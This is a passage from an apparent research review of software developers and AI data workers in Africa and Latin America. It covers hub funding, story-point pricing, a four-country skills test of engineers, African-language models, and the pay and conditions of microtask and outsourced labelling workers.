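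Funders' expectations of what a local start-up should do also influenced what developers built. Coban argues that technology made in Nairobi gained legitimacy only if it helped marginalised people, especially the rural poor. Marchant reports that foreign investors pigeonholed Kenyan founders as "social entrepreneurs". In Mexico, by contrast, investors had pushed Beltrán's interviewee Javo to switch from election monitoring to pizza delivery.

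### Who gets the money and the senior jobs

Okune and Mutuku were researchers at the iHub, and visiting researchers also wanted to interview them. They object to the figure of the "Techpreneur", a lone African genius who will solve Africa's problems but always needs more training from abroad. One Kenyan founder complained to them that, after so many capacity-building courses, local entrepreneurs must be among the most "capacitied" people in the world. Okune and Mutuku also cite a 2017 report by the investment organisation Village Capital, which found that more than 90% of funding for East African start-ups went to white immigrant founders.

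Their most useful evidence about employees concerns a Nairobi research laboratory with about 50 staff, half of them Kenyan. All the executives were foreigners, and below a certain level everyone was a Black Kenyan. Staff attributed this to immigration law. To protect Kenyan jobs, Kenya grants one type of work permit only to people whose skills employers can't find in the country, so the laboratory couldn't hire a foreigner as a junior analyst. It therefore classified its foreign staff as experts, gave them senior positions and used their expert status to justify paying them more than Kenyans.

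The rule doesn't fully explain the pattern, because although it may prevent a company from hiring foreign juniors, it doesn't stop the company from promoting Kenyans. One laboratory also can't show how common the arrangement is, but staff lists and salary bands from a few dozen employers would show that.

*Silicon Elsewhere* (Pollio, 2026) describes how Chinese technology companies, smaller start-ups and investors chose Nairobi as their base for expanding into Africa. Pollio interviewed venture capitalists, entrepreneurs, officials and data scientists, among others. He discloses that European funding supported much of his research, and that he applied for it when China's growing influence was a sensitive subject in Europe. The Chinese presence raises the question of whether a Kenyan engineer has better prospects of promotion at a Chinese company than at an American one, which studies of Silicon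 Valley's influence can't answer.

### Pricing work in four-hour units

The closest look at ordinary employees comes from a University of Pretoria master's dissertation, *Mattering the world of a mobile phone app* (Acutt, 2023). Acutt spent three months of 2022 on the design team of a small South African company that made apps for clients. The staff were between 23 and 31 years old. The director's wife ran the design team and his brother managed the office, which may have made it awkward for anyone else to complain about either of them.

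The company planned its work with Jira, a program for dividing a project into tasks and tracking who is doing them. Managers gave each task a number of "story points". One point stood for up to four hours of work and had a fixed price, so a task that took two hours cost the client as much as one that took four. Employees worked through their points in two-week periods called sprints. The company based salaries on the number of points it expected each person to complete in a month. Clients paid more per point than the employee received, and the difference was the company's profit.

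Estimates mattered under this system because if a task took longer than planned, the company had to absorb the cost or charge the client for more points. One manager told Acutt that a job estimated at 10 points might need 17, and the extra seven points, up to 28 hours of work, then went into the next sprint. Employees had some say in the estimates. When the head of design proposed two points for one task, a designer agreed because one of its pages would largely repeat another.

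Jira recorded tasks but not all the work needed to finish them. Staff got no credit in the software for clarifying instructions in morning meetings, in private messages and across the desk. An experienced designer from outside the company told Acutt that such management methods were "productionising creativity".

Employees had less influence over the product. When one client asked for three different menus in the same app, the designers warned that this would confuse users, but clients could ignore such advice. Antoine found something similar among Brazilian developers whose clients were abroad. The South African case suggests that distance is only part of the problem, because programmers who work for clients have limited control even when everyone involved is on the same continent.

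The study covers one office, where Acutt spent most of her time with designers. She never met the company's remote developers, who wrote much of the code for the screens. But the study describes things that interviews with founders rarely cover, such as who decides how long a task should take.

### Testing 48 engineers in four countries

Khosravi and Payberah tested what engineers could do, which is unusual in this literature. Their July 2026 study involved 48 software engineers in Rwanda, Uganda, Sweden and the Netherlands. Each session lasted one to two hours and included three tasks and an interview. Participants could use their preferred programming environment but not the internet or AI tools. The researchers classed anyone with more than three years' experience as senior.

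The first task was a short programming problem in which developers had to find every unique pair of numbers in a list that adds up to a given target. The simplest solution uses nested loops to compare each number with every other number. A faster one goes through the list once and stores the numbers it has seen in a hash set, which the program can search almost instantly. For 10,000 numbers, nested loops take about 50 million comparisons, while the hash set takes about 10,000 steps. Both solutions give the right answer, and the difference in speed is too small to notice on a list of five numbers.

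The table below shows how many engineers used each approach. Khosravi and Payberah published only percentages, but the percentages fit these headcounts, which add up to 48.

| Approach | Rwanda (13) | Uganda (14) | Sweden (10) | Netherlands (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash set or similar | 3 (23%) | 4 (29%) | 8 (80%) | 6 (55%) |
| Nested loops | 9 (69%) | 2 (14%) | 1 (10%) | 3 (27%) |
| Two pointers or a counter | 0 | 0 | 1 (10%) | 2 (18%) |
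| Failed or other | 1 (8%) | 8 (57%) | 0 | 0 |

Several Rwandans told the researchers that they knew a faster method but hadn't used it. They may have known it at the time, or they may have said so only after learning that it existed.

In the second task, participants explained how they would design a service that shortens web addresses. The Dutch gave consistently thorough answers, and the Swedes' answers improved with experience. The Rwandans' answers varied most, from incomplete designs to ones that matched those of senior Europeans.

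In the study's third task, participants reviewed a deliberately insecure login system, which stored passwords as plain text and let anyone change them. The researchers checked their comments against 11 types of flaw. Senior Rwandans found a wider range of flaws than senior Dutch engineers. Khosravi and Payberah say in one place that the senior Rwandans outperformed their European peers and in another that they nearly matched the Swedes, so they probably came second, behind the Swedes. Junior Rwandans did worst of all the groups. The researchers suggest that poor university teaching holds back juniors and that long hours on varied projects train seniors quickly, since many senior Rwandans reported working more than 60 hours a week. The gap could also arise because weaker engineers leave the profession before they become senior.

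Khosravi and Payberah excluded the Ugandan answers from the second and third tasks because of concerns about integrity and the use of AI tools. The study therefore provides very little evidence about how well Ugandans design or review software.

The researchers did keep the Ugandans' review comments when they compared tone. They used a program called VADER, which scores text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The average scores were +0.92 for Uganda, +0.54 for Rwanda, +0.01 for Sweden and −0.36 for the Netherlands. Khosravi and Payberah see a more supportive style of feedback in East Africa. But if chatbots wrote some of the Ugandan comments, their positive tone may come from the chatbots. VADER also scores text by its emotional words, so it can rate a blunt description of a security flaw as hostile. The Rwandan result is more believable, and it fits what participants said in interviews.

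### Low ratings from Europeans

Participants also rated engineers from all four countries on software development, problem solving and communication. Europeans rated themselves and each other highest, and often gave East Africans less than 5 out of 10. Rwandans rated themselves about equal to Europeans and slightly above Ugandans. Ugandans rated themselves below Europeans but slightly above Rwandans.

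Khosravi and Payberah conclude that Europeans systematically underestimate East African engineers. The evidence is weaker than it looks because participants rated each country's engineers in general, not the answers given in the study. A Swede who gave Rwandan engineers a 4, for example, hadn't seen the Rwandans' security reviews. That rating could be too low for the senior Rwandans who took part but roughly right for the average Rwandan engineer. The study also has hardly any valid results from Uganda to compare with the ratings.

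However, many of the Dutch participants admitted that they knew little about Rwanda or Uganda and based their ratings on general ideas about "Africa". They may have been right about the average, but they had little basis for their opinion. This matters in hiring and code review, where an engineer in Kigali may face low expectations before anyone looks at her work. Founders' complaints about local talent should also be treated with caution, since few founders had tested it either.

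A better experiment would show European engineers the same security review with different names and countries attached. If they gave it a lower score when it supposedly came from Kigali, that would be direct evidence of bias.

### What 10 to 15 people per country can show

Recruitment through professional networks favoured consultancies in Kigali and, in Europe, high achievers, so the 13 Rwandans were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true share of Rwandan engineers who would use nested loops could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

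Large differences can be detected even in small samples. Nine of 13 Rwandans used nested loops, compared with one of 10 Swedes. If the two groups coded alike, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The gap between the Rwandans and the Dutch is less certain, because one that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

The result for senior Rwandans rests on even fewer people. If about half of the 13 were senior, one more or one fewer strong reviewer would change the group's success rate on any flaw by around 15 percentage points. Khosravi and Payberah defend their sample size with research showing that 9 to 17 interviews with similar people usually uncover most of the themes. That is a good argument for the interviews, but it doesn't apply to measuring how skilled a country's engineers are.

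The study can establish that some senior engineers in Kigali review code as well as their European peers. This is enough to refute a client who assumes that hiring in Rwanda always means lower quality, but not to predict how good the next applicant will be.

### AI for African languages

Most of the developers in these studies built apps, websites and business software. A smaller group builds AI for African languages, which commercial models have often handled badly because little text in those languages is available online. The two best-known efforts are Masakhane and Lelapa AI. Masakhane, whose name roughly means "we build together" in isiZulu, began in 2019 as an online network of researchers and enthusiasts who collect data and build translation systems and other language tools. Much of its work is voluntary, although grants have paid for some of it. Lelapa AI is a company in Johannesburg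 that employs engineers and sells language technology to businesses.

A volunteer who labels Yoruba sentences for Masakhane in the evening does the same task as a paid data worker, but an employment survey won't count her. Volunteering is also easier for people with a steady income and a good internet connection. If the group publishes a dataset openly, Google can use it as freely as a start-up in Accra can, so some of the benefit of unpaid African work may go to companies that could easily have paid for it.

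Computing power limits both, but the shortage of text may limit them more. In 2024 Lelapa AI released InkubaLM, a language model for Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiZulu and isiXhosa. It has about 0.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and its training text came to about 2.4 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter per token:

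6 × (0.4 × 10⁹) × (2.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁸ calculations

That is about one fifty-thousandth of the computation GPT-3 needed. The Brazilian supercomputer that João used could in theory train the model in about 40 minutes. Failed experiments and repeated passes through the data require more computation, but for a model this small, finding enough good text is harder. Training a much larger model on the same text would bring limited gains.

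The hub studies can't show how these developers work, since the researchers finished their fieldwork before Masakhane began. It would be useful to know how many of Masakhane's contributors have paid jobs in AI and whether volunteering helped them get those jobs.

### Leaving the country, or only the local job market

Emigration could weaken African AI by taking away experienced engineers, whom start-ups already find scarce. The 11-city study offers indirect evidence that at least some people who leave come back with skills that local employers value. A founder in Abidjan listed colleagues who had studied or worked in Ghana, India, Canada, Morocco, England and the United States. But researchers who interview people in African cities don't meet the engineers who stayed abroad, so they can't say how many there are.

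As in Brazil, developers can leave the local job market without moving. The Nigerian freelancer was almost as unavailable to a Lagos start-up that wanted to hire him as if he had emigrated. Meanwhile, Friederici and colleagues found that Nairobi attracted programmers from Europe and the United States who often took pay cuts to work there.

Emigration may harm African-language AI less than it harms a start-up that needs staff in the office, because a Hausa speaker in Berlin can still contribute to an online project. To measure the overall effect of emigration, researchers could track the graduates of several computer science departments, recording every few years where they live, who employs them and which country the employer is in.

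### Views on AI ethics

None of these seven studies was designed to ask developers about biased algorithms, surveillance or dependence on American models, as Seto's study in Brazil was. Radiya-Dixit and Christin interviewed AI ethics specialists, including Africans, but these specialists have probably thought about such subjects more than a programmer at a bank has.

In 2020 a Kenyan government training programme gave its innovation award to a system that would photograph speeding cars and text the driver a demand to pay a fine or appear in court. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, sponsored the programme. Okune and Mutuku see the award as a sign that officials call a project "local innovation" when it extends state surveillance. A supporter could answer that speeding kills people and that many European countries use similar cameras. The winner's own opinion is missing. A study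 could ask whether the developer worried about how the police might use the database or saw the system purely as a way to prevent crashes.

Some interviewees expressed broader political views. A start-up employee in Nairobi told Friederici and colleagues that Africans should produce their own Uber or Airbnb, because a single global culture might not be a good thing. Another of Marchant's interviewees, a Kenyan entrepreneur, was frustrated that Zuckerberg funded public institutions in the United States but in Africa chose Andela, a private company that trains developers. These remarks resemble Brazilian arguments for technological sovereignty, but a few quotations aren't enough to tell how many developers agree.

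### French-speaking, Portuguese-speaking and North African countries

Friederici and colleagues partly fill one gap in the wider literature, its coverage of French- and Portuguese-speaking Africa. Abidjan (eight), Dakar (five), Cameroon (eight) and Maputo (17) account for 28% of their 135 companies, and Maputo has as many as Nairobi. However, the interviews there also concentrated on founders, and no study like Acutt's describes daily work in a French- or Portuguese-speaking office.

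Most programming documentation appears first in English, and a developer in Dakar may have to learn from it in a third or fourth language. But French gives her access to clients in France, Belgium and Quebec who would be less likely to choose a developer in Lagos. Former French colonies in West and Central Africa also use currencies tied to the euro, so a developer in Abidjan who is paid in euros gains little when other African currencies fall.

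None of the seven studies covers North Africa. Friederici and colleagues expected Egypt to have a moderately active digital economy, similar to Ghana's or Senegal's, but they limited their project to sub-Saharan Africa because its countries were the last to connect to the global network of undersea cables. A programmer in Cairo or Casablanca may work in Arabic or French for clients in the Gulf or in Paris, so the experience of start-ups in Nairobi may have little relevance to her job.

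## Data work on microtask platforms

Research on programmers in Latin America and Africa relies mostly on interviews, but researchers have surveyed hundreds of data workers at a time with long questionnaires. They can do this because some microtask platforms let anyone post a paid task, including a questionnaire. These surveys are the best source on who does this work and what they earn, although they reach only people active on those platforms at the time.

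### From the client's order to the worker's pay

A task begins with a client that needs data, such as a carmaker that wants someone to outline every pedestrian in 100,000 street photographs. The client writes instructions, lists the labels that workers may use and splits the job into small pieces. It can also restrict the job to certain countries or languages.

The most detailed accounts of what happens next come from Venezuela. For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) analysed 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 people, including 31 workers on three platforms they call Tasksource, Workerhub and Clickrating. Posada's *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work* draws on 38 interviews from 2021 with workers on the same platforms. The studies share an author and probably some participants, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

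Workers are not paid for the time they spend finding tasks, or for the training and tests they must complete before starting one. Workerhub lets users choose between tasks, while Tasksource and Clickrating mostly assign them. On Clickrating, some tasks disappear within seconds, and workers rely on bots that alert them when one appears. After finding a task, workers have to pass a qualifying exam. Tasksource also requires a week-long course called a "boot camp", followed by more tests.

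Posada found that pay ranged from 30 cents per 1,000 tasks to a few dollars for a single task. Sorting an image into a category takes one click and pays the least. Segmentation, which means marking the exact outline of each object in an image, can take an hour and pays more.

Software then checks the answers in three ways. It slips in items that the client has already labelled, shows workers the same item twice to test their consistency, and compares their answers with those of other workers. Miceli and Posada's account of the third check draws partly on earlier observations of Amazon Mechanical Turk. This check can penalise a correct answer, for example when four out of five workers mistake a scooter for a motorcycle and the fifth labels it correctly.

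A worker who fails these checks can lose the payment, access to the task or the whole account, usually without an explanation. The platforms pay out only when a balance reaches a minimum of $5 to $12, and anyone they expel before then loses the money. One worker, Juan, said Workerhub had banned him even though his accuracy score was high. He opened a second account with the same email address, worked for another week and received nothing for that either.

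Platforms pay Venezuelan workers for accepted tasks in dollars or cryptocurrency, which go into a digital wallet rather than a bank account. Workers sell this currency to local traders for bolívares, which they must spend before inflation erodes their value. *Deeply Embedded Wages* (Posada, 2024) describes a large network of firms and other intermediaries that handle these payments. One wallet company used facial recognition to confirm users' identities. Roberto, a Black worker, waited a month for the company to approve him while his platform threatened to close unverified accounts.

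### Labels that workers can't change

Workers usually choose from a fixed menu of the client's labels, and on all three platforms they could neither add a label nor suggest one. One task asked them to sort faces as White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian or "ambiguous". These categories made little sense to many of the Latin Americans who had to apply them. Gonzalo, who labelled hate speech, said that clients wouldn't count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, and that workers who disagreed would have their answers marked wrong.

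Instructions often include threats, such as banning workers who give low-quality answers and withholding their pay. In practice, quality means agreement with the client. Workers share guides in Spanish that explain confusing instructions and how to avoid a ban. These guides help workers keep their income, but they probably also make the answers more uniform, since they are meant to help everyone give the response the client expects.

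Clients have a good reason to want consistency. Tasksource's trainers told workers to think like a machine, explaining that a self-driving car might react wrongly if someone had labelled a police car as an ordinary one. This argument is persuasive for police cars but much less so for race or hate speech, where people disagree about the categories themselves. Even for street scenes, a client's instructions can have gaps. One client's instructions covered pedestrians sitting on the ground, and the client had to update them to include people lying on benches.

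The documents and interviews show clearly that workers have little say over labels, but not how much better the data would be if they had more. To find out, a client could let one group of Venezuelan workers propose labels and comment on the instructions, give another group the usual fixed labels, and compare the models trained on each set of data. This seems practical, since Clickrating already let workers comment on some answers.

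### An hourly wage in Brazil

The price of a task says little about hourly pay, because workers also spend time looking for tasks and lose money when clients reject their work. The figures for Brazil in Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, allow a rough estimate. The Brazilian respondents earned an average of $112 a month from data work and spent about 15.5 hours a week on it:

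- 15.5 hours × 52 weeks ÷ 12 months ≈ 67.2 hours a month
- $112 ÷ 67.2 hours ≈ $1.67 an hour

The article doesn't report search time or rejection rates, so the next step relies on assumptions. Suppose that the 15.5 hours cover only the tasks themselves, that each hour of tasks requires another 20 minutes of unpaid searching and testing, and that clients reject a tenth of the work by value:

- 67.2 hours × 80 ÷ 60 ≈ 89.6 hours a month
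- $112 × 0.9 = $100.80
- $100.80 ÷ 89.6 hours ≈ $1.13 an hour

Brazil's minimum wage was about $256 a month at the time, or $1.34 an hour for a 44-hour week. The average data worker therefore earned a quarter more than the minimum wage if the reported hours and earnings already account for searching for tasks and rejected work, or a sixth less if they don't. Employees on the minimum wage also receive paid holidays and a thirteenth month's salary.

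Neither figure describes a typical worker, because a few high earners pull up the average. The survey's task counts are also hard to interpret. Four in five Brazilian respondents said they did fewer than ten tasks a month, which fits poorly with an average of 67 hours unless many counted a whole batch or project as one task.

### Who does the work in four countries

Tubaro and colleagues recruited respondents through paid tasks on Microworkers, a US-based platform open to workers worldwide. They surveyed Spanish speakers there in December 2020 and January 2021, and repeated the survey in 2022 on Clickworker, another international platform. They surveyed Brazilians only on Microworkers, in January 2023. They also interviewed 15 Argentines, 22 Venezuelans and 15 Brazilians.

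The same research group later ran a survey in Egypt. For *Data Work in Egypt* (2025), Raymond, Neveux and colleagues collected 639 complete responses on Microworkers and Clickworker between May and September 2024, and held focus groups with 26 people, mostly in 2025.

| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 220 | 477 | 214 | 639 |
| Women | 30% | 64% | 36% | 24% |
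| Bachelor's degree or higher | 41% | 43% | 63% | 70% |
| Data work is the main income | 31% | 34% | 75% | No comparable figure |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $83 | $112 | $70 | $59 |

In Argentina, data work was mostly a way to earn extra dollars. About half of the respondents had a job or their own business outside the platforms, and 55% saved what they earned, while only 20% spent it on necessities. The gap between the official and street exchange rates made even a small income in dollars worth having. But a third of respondents earned almost nothing, and the average was $83, compared with the $614 that a registered employee typically earned. Few could live on data work because platforms didn't offer enough of it.

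**Brazil.** Two thirds of the respondents were women, many of them mothers who could fit tasks around childcare. Data work was the main source of income for almost 40% of the women, compared with 24% of the men. Women earned slightly more from data work than men did, partly because they logged in more often. Tubaro and colleagues suggest that Brazil's steadier economy made data work unattractive to people with better options, so it attracted part-timers, the unemployed and informal workers.

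**Venezuela.** Three quarters of the respondents relied mainly on data work for income, and 68% spent the money on necessities. Many had degrees in engineering or computing and used their skills to write scripts that sped up tasks or to work around slow connections. Tubaro and colleagues call this a "virtual brain drain", since these people stay in the country but their skills no longer serve its economy. Data work brought in an average of $70 a month, about half the average Venezuelan wage of $138 that Tubaro and colleagues cite, but far above the minimum wage, which workers told Miceli and Posada was worth about $1 a month in March 2021. Tubaro and colleagues' statement that even the smallest tasks compare favourably with local wages therefore needs qualifying.

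Informality took a different form in each country. Brazilians often came to the platforms from informal jobs. Argentines needed informal currency traders to get a good rate for their dollars, which favoured people who already understood finance and had a formal job to fall back on. Venezuelans used such traders too, and learned the work through informal online groups. The survey reports the share of respondents with an informal job only for Brazil (12%), so the comparison rests mainly on interviews and national statistics. The first Spanish-language questionnaires went out during the pandemic and the Brazilian one later. This difference in timing could explain some of the gap in earnings, but probably not why the share of women was twice as high in Brazil as in Argentina.

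**Egypt.** Monthly income averaged $59 but varied widely. Nearly half of those who reported their earnings had made less than $30 in the previous month, and about 4% had made more than $300. Raymond and colleagues point out that the average is less than half of Egypt's minimum wage of about $147 a month. But respondents worked only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms, and the minimum wage is for a full-time job. Their reported average of $1.22 an hour is well above the minimum wage, which comes to roughly 70 cents an hour for a 48-hour week. The hourly rate is still low, but the shortage of work is a bigger reason people can't live on the income.

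Raymond and colleagues compare the $1.22 with an average of $4.43 an hour for developing countries, which they attribute to a 2018 report by the International Labour Organization. That comparison looks wrong, because Tubaro and colleagues cite the same report for averages of $4.70 in North America and only $1.33 in Africa. Egyptian pay has barely changed when compared with the African figure, and Raymond and colleagues themselves describe hourly rates as "frozen".

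Egyptians also had trouble collecting their pay. One worker said that Clickworker held earnings for 39 days before sending them to PayPal, and they then reached his card only at the start of the next month. Another 120 respondents used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to transfer their money.

### Shared and fake accounts

An hourly wage also leaves out the relatives who make the work possible. None of the workers Posada interviewed in 2021 lived alone, and in most cases platform work provided most or all of the household's income. Wives, mothers and aunts usually did the cooking and cleaning so that someone else could stay at the computer. In one family, María and Rogelio shared two computers with three of their four children, who filled in while their parents cooked or rested. Researchers would struggle to describe this arrangement using surveys that ask one person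 about hours and earnings, and the platform's operators may not know it exists.

Some workers in Brazil needed accounts with fake identities to work on Mechanical Turk. In *Platform scams*, Grohmann, Pereira and colleagues (2022) use the term "platform scam" for the dishonesty and uncertainty they see in how platforms manage workers through software. Their cases are these workers, Uber drivers, and click farms, where the platform leads workers to deceive others with bots and fake accounts. Guerra and Pereira, two of the co-authors, argue that platforms hold the advantage because they define what counts as cheating and can change the rules overnight.

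The concept works best where a platform keeps money that someone has earned, as Juan's did. It is less convincing when workers face only uncertainty, since a platform that runs out of tasks hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. The evidence comes from online observation, workers' videos, interviews and earlier studies, so it shows that these practices occur but not how common they are.

It is also unclear whether click farm work counts as data work. Tubaro and colleagues include it because recommendation software learns from likes and shares, whoever makes them. But social media companies try to remove fake likes from their data. Studies that include click farms will find many more Brazilian data workers than studies limited to tasks ordered by AI developers.

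### Rwanda, South Africa and Zimbabwe

Evidence on microtask workers in sub-Saharan Africa is much thinner. For *Trapped in the Matrix*, Dinika interviewed 41 platform workers in 2021, 20 in Rwanda, 12 in Zimbabwe and nine in South Africa. Only eight did microtasks. The others were 12 ride-hailing drivers, six couriers and 15 freelancers, including programmers and clerical workers.

Dinika's general finding is that platforms promise flexibility while their software restricts what people can earn and when they can refuse work. For data work, the support comes mainly from one Zimbabwean microtask worker, who said that some weeks brought many tasks and others hardly any, however long he stayed online. His occupation is uncertain, because the article attributes other remarks by the same numbered participant to a freelancer and a driver. Dinika doesn't name the microtask platforms or say whether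 their clients were AI developers. His participants do name Uber, Bolt and inDrive, which use algorithms to assign rides, but drivers on those platforms aren't data workers.

Dinika describes a transcriptionist in Kigali whose deadline clashed with a neighbour's funeral. Missing the funeral would anger the community, and missing the deadline could mean a bad rating or the loss of the job. A human manager might have given the worker a day off, but the platform offered no way to ask for one. Transcripts can be used to train speech recognition systems, though Dinika doesn't say whether these were.

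### Specialists who write and grade answers

AI developers now also pay specialists for work that requires their training. A chemist might write a question that the current model gets wrong, supply a worked solution and list the points a good answer must include. Other specialists grade the model's answers against that list, and engineers use the grades to train the model. In September 2025 the American company xAI dismissed about 500 people from its in-house annotation team and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold.

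Specialist work still usually passes through an intermediary. Some of the Egyptian respondents had used Outlier, which belongs to the US data company Scale AI. Applicants for specialist work typically have to prove their expertise with a degree, a test or an interview. But on ordinary microtask platforms, qualifications may seem to be a disadvantage. One participant in the Egyptian focus groups wondered whether to stop mentioning his engineering degree.

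Many data workers in these countries have the education for specialist work. At an illustrative $15 an hour, a Brazilian worker would earn the survey's monthly average in about seven and a half hours. But a degree doesn't help if clients restrict the best tasks to North Americans or want native English speakers, and people with the right degree may still have to wait for a project.

Better terms can also be temporary. *How do platforms pay data workers?*, by Posada, Quijano and Tubaro, examines Remotasks Plus Venezuela, a scheme that offered training and a minimum hourly wage. Another Scale AI subsidiary ran it from March 2020 to April 2021.

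None of the four country surveys ran past 2024 or reported specialists separately, so they can't show how many people had moved into specialist work by 2026 or what they earned. Such data would help test Posada's (2026) broader argument in *Platform Extractivism* that data-work platforms extract value from long-standing inequalities between countries. Paying a Venezuelan engineer the same rate as an American for the same question would count against this claim, at least for specialists, while a large gap in pay for equally good answers would support it.

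### People the surveys miss

Surveys run on Microworkers and Clickworker can't reach people those platforms have banned, and they miss most of those who quit because they earned too little. When Tubaro and colleagues contacted their earlier respondents again in 2022, many in Spanish-speaking countries had left, though fewer in Argentina and Venezuela than elsewhere. The surveys therefore probably understate how often data work goes badly.

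The surveys also miss workers on platforms that researchers can't join as clients. Tasksource, Workerhub and Clickrating accept orders only from selected AI developers, so Posada couldn't post a questionnaire there. Someone who labels images for self-driving cars all day on one of these platforms would appear in the surveys only if she also used Microworkers or Clickworker. It is unclear whether including these workers would raise or lower the average pay.

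Surveys can also get workers' locations and identities wrong. Some Venezuelans use software that disguises their location to get better-paid tasks, and a survey based on the platform's records would count them in the wrong country. María's family might appear as one respondent with very long hours. Someone with several accounts could appear more than once unless the researchers caught the duplicates.

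Recruiting outside the platforms creates a different bias. Posada found most of his participants through online groups where data workers share tips and warn each other about faulty tasks. In Brazil, however, only 22% of the survey respondents took part in such groups, and most of those mainly read others' posts. Studies that recruit through these groups are likely to overstate how connected data workers are.

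## Data work inside outsourcing firms

Surveys run on the platforms Microworkers and Clickworker miss people who label images or moderate posts as employees of an outsourcing firm. To reach them, researchers need either the employer's permission or a way to meet staff outside work. In *Digital labour at economic margins*, Anwar and Graham draw on a study that used both. Between 2014 and 2019, they interviewed more than 200 people in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Uganda, including workers, managers, officials and trade unionists.

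### Image labelling in a rural African town

In 2017, Anwar and Graham visited a foreign-owned centre in a rural African town, about ten hours' drive from the nearest international airport. They had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so they name neither the company nor the country. The centre had opened in 2012 in old shipping containers with a satellite connection. By 2017, 300 people worked there in three eight-hour shifts, earning about $300 a month, a decent salary for the area. A manager explained that labelling data doesn't need as reliable a connection as answering phones, so the company could operate where a call centre couldn't. The company also presented itself as bringing jobs to marginal places, an approach the industry calls impact sourcing.

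Much of the work was for self-driving cars. Workers outlined everything in photographs of American streets, including wires, leaves and in one case a bird on a pole. An image took one to five hours. The target was seven images a shift, or about 69 minutes each, so anyone who got a five-hour image would miss it. At 22 shifts a month, a worker who always met the target would earn about $1.95 an image. A supervisor checked the results before they went back to the client.

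Anwar and Graham write that the centre never told workers what their labels were for. One worker still said that a client was building software to detect how far a driver's eyes were open, while another said only that the client wanted lots of tagged images. Some workers apparently learned or guessed the purpose, but they relied on the images the client chose for clues.

The methods appendix to Anwar and Graham (2022), *The Digital Continent*, shows how hard it is to meet workers at outsourcing firms. Most managers refused access because of confidentiality agreements with clients. One South African executive allowed 20-minute interviews with four workers. The researchers then waited near street vendors outside call centres at lunchtime, which led to two interviews. They had more success through LinkedIn and personal introductions, and eventually interviewed 67 employees of 18 firms. Only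 18 of the 67 mainly handled data, for example by labelling images or writing content. The rest worked in sales, technical support or customer service, so the book is better evidence about call centres than about AI work.

### From the AI company to the worker's desk

An AI company that outsources labelling agrees a volume, a deadline and a standard of accuracy with a contractor. The contractor's sales staff are often based near the client. The rural centre's sales team, for example, was in San Francisco. The office that does the work hires and trains people, and team leaders explain the client's instructions and enforce daily quotas. Quality analysts check samples before the results go back to the client. When the client changes the instructions or ends the project, the contractor has to retrain its staff, move them or let them go.

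Several companies may stand between a worker and the client. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) describes a worker in France who checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The client, an American technology company, used a Chinese platform. The platform advertised the job on a Japanese website, a Spanish subcontractor recruited for it, and an Italian contractor managed the daily work. If the worker's pay had been late, it would have been hard to work out which company to ask.

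Unlike platform workers, employees of outsourcing firms usually have a desk, a computer and a monthly salary, and can ask a team leader what an instruction means. But managers can watch them more closely, and they can't choose their hours. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development agency GIZ, describes software that tracks workers' keystrokes, errors and output in real time.

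Tubaro and colleagues argue that the choice between a firm and a platform depends partly on the task. A client who needs recordings of 10,000 different voices can recruit people cheaply on a platform. A client has reason to prefer a contractor with a stable team if the workers will see confidential material or need months to learn complicated labels. Such a client is also paying for confidentiality agreements.

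### Seventeen firms and 43 countries

Pidoux and colleagues worked with members of the African Content Moderators Union between August 2024 and March 2025 to make the widest map of these firms in Africa. Union members listed companies they knew, and the researchers added details from corporate websites. The workers' knowledge mattered because firms change their names.

The map covers 17 firms and 43 of Africa's 55 countries. Only ten of the firms had active operations on the continent, and five of those had their headquarters there, in Kenya, Mauritius or South Africa. Others hired Africans remotely. The researchers found client information for only seven firms. Most clients were in the United States and Europe, but Realm Digital's included two African companies, the South African bank Standard Bank and the phone company Vodacom.

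The figure of 43 countries probably overstates how widespread data work is. Many of these firms also run call centres and other services, so an office in a country doesn't prove that anyone there labels data. The map could leave out firms that the union's members had never encountered. Pidoux and colleagues say the map mainly reflects knowledge from East and West Africa, so a small company in Tunis or Luanda could easily be missing.

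### What 81 workers reported

The same project surveyed 81 people through the union's network. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies.

| Question | People who answered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Place of work | 67 | On site 37; partly remote 27; fully remote 3 |
| Contract length | 63 | Under 3 months 15; 3–6 months 5; 6–12 months 22; over 12 months 14; no contract 7 |
| Contract renewals | 55 | None 13; one 14; two 4; three or more 20; didn't know 4 |
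| Contracted hours a day | 61 | 4–6 hours 1; 6–8 hours 33; over 8 hours 27 |
| Actual hours a day | 62 | 4–6 hours 3; 6–8 hours 21; over 8 hours 38 |
| Monthly pay | 58 | Under $100 5; $100–250 8; $251–500 34; $501–1,000 9; preferred not to say 2 |
| Problems at work | 63 | Low pay 56; emotional stress 54; fear of reprisal for speaking up 52; sudden termination 47; no psychological support 47; no social or labour rights 45; few chances of promotion 43; strict confidentiality 42; unclear expectations 40 |

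Pidoux and colleagues state that 42 of 58 people, or 72%, earned $500 a month or less, but they leave out the five who earned under $100. The correct figure is 47, or 81%.

Short contracts were mostly found at Sama, which had employed 14 of the 15 people with contracts of under three months and 18 of the 20 whose contracts were renewed at least three times. Workers on such contracts can stay in the same job for years while facing possible dismissal every few weeks. Not all outsourcing relies on short contracts. According to an industry report that Anwar and Graham cite, about 76% of staff in South African call centres were full-time and permanent in 2017, down from 92% two years earlier.

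More people worked over eight hours a day than had contracts to do so. At Sama, 11 of the 24 people with contracts for six to eight hours said they worked longer. Most of those at Majorel Kenya, the other main employer in the survey, worked the hours they had agreed to. These answers are hard to convert into weekly hours without knowing how many days people worked, since a 45-hour week means nine hours a day over five days but seven and a half over six.

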